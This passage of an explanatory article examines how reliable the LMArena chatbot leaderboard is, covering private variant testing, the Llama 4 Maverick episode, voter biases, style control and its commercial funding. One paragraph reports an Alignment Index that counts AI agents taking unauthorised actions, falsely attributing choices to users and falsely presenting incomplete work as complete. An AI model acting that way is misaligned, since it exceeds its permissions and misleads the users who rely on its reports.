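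This shows that removing a model can reorder a ranking, but not how often that happens on the Arena. The researchers chose models whose strengths reverse almost completely between the two tasks. Real models that are good at one kind of question tend to be good at others too, and the effect of any one removal is spread across hundreds of opponents.

A second simulation had seven models and 2,000 battles. The scores ranked the models correctly when every model could meet every other, but put the four weakest in the wrong order when the researchers allowed only some pairings. Again, they didn't show that Arena's real data had become sparse enough for this to happen. The data was fairly dense through at least August 2024. In a public log of 129 models, about a third of all possible pairs had 50 or more votes with a clear winner.

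### What the real votes show

That count of pairs comes from *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, in which Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested whether one score per model can correctly predict the result of every pairing. They found that it can't when the models are closely related. Based on how both models did against others, Llama 3 70B should have won 60.3% of its decisive battles against Llama 3 8B, but it won 64.7%.

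Bakshi and colleagues' explanation is that similar models give similar answers, so voters judge them on the few details that differ. Unrelated models differ in many ways, so the choice between them depends more on taste. To measure the effect, they multiplied the score gap between related models by whatever factor best fitted the votes. The factor was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes in one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. Votes from 2025 gave a similar but less certain result.

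The overall ranking hardly changed when they corrected for this. The average model moved by 2.2 points and none moved by more than 8, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. The Arena's practice of showing new models more often wasn't responsible for the effect, which remained when they dropped each model's first four weeks.

The finding matters more to a company choosing between private variants, because if it looks only at their Arena scores, it will underestimate how often the better one would win a direct comparison. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that about 260 direct votes would be enough to estimate the true win rate to within about 3 percentage points.

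Another possible problem is that voters seem to have become more demanding as better models appeared. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* follows 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of voters who marked both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise was just as clear among returning users, and changes in prompt difficulty didn't explain it.

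Voters' preferences between the models were steadier. Among votes with a clear winner, the stronger model's share fell in the early months of the data, when there were few votes, but showed no trend in 2024. This is the best available evidence on whether old results go out of date, and it suggests that for most models they did so slowly, even as the mix of prompts changed. But the share is an average, so opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out, and the data end before the removals that the researchers counted.

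Rising standards could still shrink the gaps between scores. If a "both bad" vote counts as a tie, more of these votes will bring two models' results closer to even. For example, if the stronger model always wins two-thirds of the decisive votes, but the share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56%, about as much as it fell in 2024, the measured gap between the models would shrink from 83 points to 66. A model that left the Arena early would keep results from when voters were easier to please, and its score gaps with other models would reflect that.

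## What did the Arena change after Llama 4 and the paper?

In April 2025, the Arena promised to change its rules after Meta took second place with a model it hadn't released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared at the end of that month.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025. The entry that came second on the Arena was Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Its weights differed from the ones people could download.

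When users raised questions, the Arena published more than 2,000 battle results and said it would add the downloadable version of Llama 4. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, it wrote that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model for human preference. Willison later called the statement a "pseudo-apology" for letting the episode happen.

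The downloadable version did "significantly worse", according to The Decoder. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison that the released model had no such tuning, "so it's further down". This is unusually direct evidence that a company can win votes by tuning for them. It doesn't show whether the tuned version was less useful, because outsiders never got to use that version for ordinary work.

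In its reply to the paper a few weeks later, Arena wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, but the experimental Maverick was an exception.

The Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, are much stricter. A provider that wants a public score before general release must publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks and let visitors chat with it on the site. It must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, the Arena removes the model until it can test it again. These rules would have kept the experimental Maverick off the ranking, but they don't stop a company from tuning a model for votes and then releasing that same model.

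The April 2026 version of the policy also let a provider choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. A provider could have used this to make a model chattier on the Arena than elsewhere. Arena has since dropped the sentence that gave providers this choice, but the policy doesn't specify which prompt to use.

### Five recommendations and what became of them

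The paper's recommendations went well beyond the Maverick problem. The Arena has fully adopted one of the five.

| Recommendation | The Arena's response in 2025 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score | No promise | Refused: providers get the results privately |
| Cap each provider's private variants | Promised a clear rule that all providers may test several | Refused: the rule sets no number |
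| Remove open and proprietary models evenly | No promise | Not adopted: the criteria don't mention licences |
| Choose pairs that most reduce uncertainty | Said fairer sampling was under review | Not adopted: roughly equal chances, with adjustments |
| List all removals | Promised to mark retired models | Adopted: public list since June 2025 |

The Arena also made its own promise to label a model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes after release, if more than 10 models had been tested privately in parallel. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it introduced the label on 18 September 2025 but called it "preliminary". The label covers more models than promised, because it applies even if a provider tested only one model anonymously before release. But the policy now requires "enough" new votes instead of 2,000, so outsiders can't check when the label should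 come off.

New votes correct for luck, but readers can't tell from the label whether a model was its provider's only entry or the best of 27. The Arena could remove the luck immediately by counting only votes cast after release. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards. Doing this for every privately tested model would widen confidence intervals at launch, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

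The Arena limits private testing overall, but not for each provider. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Private models can therefore fill at most 40% of the places in battles, though one company could still take most of that share.

The list of retired models is an improvement, but the criteria for retiring them are no easier to audit than before, because Arena now gives those criteria only as examples of when it might retire a model. Arena could also still remove models silently and leave them off the list, which someone could detect only by measuring sampling rates again.

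The sampling rule has become vaguer. In April 2026, the Arena gave new and leading models as examples of models it might show more often. The current version mentions only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". In July 2025, the Arena improved how it reweights votes, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties, but that doesn't give smaller providers more data.

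LMArena's written commitments on data have weakened. In mid-2025, it promised to publish 100% of the votes behind the public ranking, so that anyone could reproduce it. In its current policy, it promises only "a fraction of the data collected from the platform". That fraction could still include every vote, since the platform also collects conversations, but LMArena no longer explicitly promises this. The policy also no longer includes the old 20% limit on the share of a private model's votes that the Arena would give the model's developer.

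### Is it good to tune a model for votes?

The Arena refused to limit private testing partly because it thinks the practice is useful. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing and data help companies "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Arena co-founder Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor, told TechCrunch that the paper contained "questionable analysis". The Arena invited all providers to submit more models and improve their performance on human preference.

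There is a good case for measuring preferences. In 2024 the journalist Benj Edwards argued, in a passage Willison quoted, that fixed benchmarks don't convey what it is like to use a chatbot, and that side-by-side comparisons are a better way to judge one. For a birthday speech or a bedtime story, the user's opinion is nearly all that matters.

Andrej Karpathy, an engineer formerly at Tesla and OpenAI, doubted that the votes measured quality well. He became suspicious when a Gemini model ranked first by a wide margin but did worse when he used it himself, while Claude 3.5, one of the best models he had tried, ranked much lower. He also noticed that some small models with little knowledge of the world ranked near the top. Sara Hooker, a co-author of the paper who then led Cohere's research lab, argued that the ranking's "outsized influence demands scientific integrity". Karpathy described only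 his own experience, but the Arena's own analysis supports part of his complaint.

In *Does style matter?* (2024), the organisers at LMSYS asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Claude so low. They concluded that style had a strong effect, because the ranking changed once they adjusted for the length of the answers and for markdown, the formatting that produces headings, bold text and lists.

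The adjustment adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula. If length were the only feature, the formula would be

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + c × d))

where d is how much longer A's answer is and c is the effect of length, estimated from all the votes. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A writes longer answers and wins 55% of their battles. The ordinary formula would put A about 35 points ahead. If answers that much longer usually win 55% of the time between equally strong models, the adjusted formula would put A and B level.

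Arena's *FAQ* describes style control as part of its scoring system. The correction is useful, but it covers only features the organisers measure, such as length and formatting, which have little to do with flattery or misplaced confidence. It can also discount some real quality, since answers are sometimes longer because they contain more of what the user needs.

The organisers found two more biases in 2026, after they began turning 10% of one-to-one chats into battles. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The Arena now corrects for both biases as it does for style.

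A harder problem is that voters can't reward accuracy they have no way to check. The Arena has partly addressed this criticism. Its *Product Changelog* (2026) lists a July ranking that considers factual accuracy as well as preference. In October the Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) take unauthorised actions, attribute choices to users who never made them, or falsely present work as complete. The last category includes an agent covering only seven of eight points in a set of slides when the user asked for everything.

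In November the Arena stopped relying on users' objections to find these failures. AI judges from several laboratories now read each sampled session in full, and the Arena counts a failure when most of them agree. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the Arena's announcements, the Arena made the change because users don't notice or report some failures. Measured failure rates generally rose, although the models' order stayed broadly the same. The Arena changed its definitions at the same time, so the rise doesn't measure how many failures users had missed. Users probably miss fewer failures in an ordinary chat than in an agent session, where much of the work happens out of sight.

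In July 2026, the Arena also launched AutoEvals, which rank models using AI systems built from millions of past user preferences. These systems are likely to reproduce the voters' biases, and a company could test against them far more often than against people. Goodhart's law is therefore a more serious concern for AutoEvals than for the original ranking.

### A ranking funded by the companies on it

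The Arena now earns money from the companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI laboratories and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with the Arena's users. Annualized revenue was $30 million around the end of 2025. The chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that it had passed $100 million by June 2026. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January and $3.1 billion in October, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

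The concern appears in the title of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Bond-rating agencies have a similar problem, because bond issuers pay for the ratings. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Arena's customers pay for what they use and that the revenue isn't recurring. This may make the problem worse, because a large laboratory unhappy with its treatment could presumably cut its spending quickly.

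The Arena responds that it is neutral. When it announced its first investors, LMArena said that commercial success should "never come at the cost of community trust or great science". TechCrunch has discussed the company's idea of "structural neutrality". Blind voting helps protect that neutrality because a provider can't simply buy a higher score from visitors, and so does making the code that turns votes into scores public.

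But the Arena itself decides how often to show each model, how many private variants it has room for, and how much data to share. The original dispute was about these decisions, and the current policy sets no firm numbers for any one company. There is no public evidence that paying customers get better treatment, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it if they did. Adopting the recommendations it turned down in 2025, especially capping variants and publishing every score, would now help protect the Arena's reputation.

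### How close is the top of the ranking?

Small advantages matter more when the leading models are close together. These were the top ten on the main text ranking for the week ending 6 September 2026, as listed in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site:

| Place | Model | Company | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 |
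| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | Anthropic | 1505 ± 4 | 72,099 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Anthropic | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 (high) | Anthropic | 1502 ± 4 | 60,103 |
| 5 | Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | Meta | 1499 ± 10 | 3,240 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1498 ± 3 | 76,015 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 1494 ± 4 | 61,238 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | Google | 1494 ± 9 | 5,125 |
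| 9 | Claude Opus 5 (high) | Anthropic | 1493 ± 5 | 35,174 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 1492 ± 5 | 24,064 |

Only 15 points separate first from tenth, so the leader should win about 52% of its battles with the tenth-placed model. Under the Arena's old rule for ties, six of these ten models would have shared first place. Luck could add 13 points to the score of the best of 27 identical variants, which is almost the whole gap between first and tenth. The order has probably changed since, because the Arena added Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

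The models were much further apart on the ranking for web development, where users ask for a working page or app. First and tenth were 172 points apart that week, so the first should beat the tenth about 73% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 133 points above Claude Fable 5 there, but three points below it on the text ranking. The two entries may have used different settings. Even so, text votes seem to detect some large improvements poorly, perhaps because most everyday prompts are now easy for every leading model.

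In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how few votes they could remove to change the leader. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones, and recalculated the scores in full. On Chatbot Arena data, removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in a set of 50,000, was enough to replace the model in first place.

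This is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers looked for the most damaging votes to remove. Losing one or two at random would almost never matter. The result mostly means that the top two models were nearly tied, which readers could already see from the confidence intervals, but it is still a good reason not to treat first place as a meaningful win. Rankings from MT-bench, a test with carefully written questions and expert judges, were harder to change this way. Replacing human voters with AI judges didn't consistently help.

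Honest votes aren't the only worry, since other researchers have found that people can also shift the rankings by voting dishonestly on purpose.

Close scores also give companies a reason to enter near-copies of the same model. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, proved that this can benefit a company even when voters behave as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and every entry is public. Each copy gives the company another chance at a high score by luck. Copies also change the competition other models face, but this effect is small when there are many votes. Copying is worthwhile when a model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first, either overall or in a category such as open-weight models. In simulations based on Arena data, some models rose substantially with only one or a few copies.

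Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each company to rank its own models. If the votes put two of them in the opposite order, both get the lower of the two scores. Suppose a company enters two identical copies of a model, X and Y, and ranks X first. If X scores 1490 and Y scores 1505, both end up with 1490. If X scores 1505 and Y scores 1490, both keep their scores. Either way, the company's best score is X's, as if it had never entered Y.

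The method also discourages companies from ranking their models dishonestly, because a strong model placed below a weak one can lose points. Hays and colleagues proved that the most a company can gain by entering copies shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes for each pair of models, so four times as many votes would halve that limit. If companies rank their own models correctly, the overall ranking becomes more accurate.

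You-Rank-We-Rank wouldn't solve private testing by itself. A company could still test 27 variants in private, enter only the winner, and have nothing to rank. To prevent this, the Arena would have to make companies rank their variants before seeing any votes, and then publish every variant's score. That would make private testing much less appealing to companies, which use it to find out which variant voters prefer. The Arena's current policy includes no such rule.
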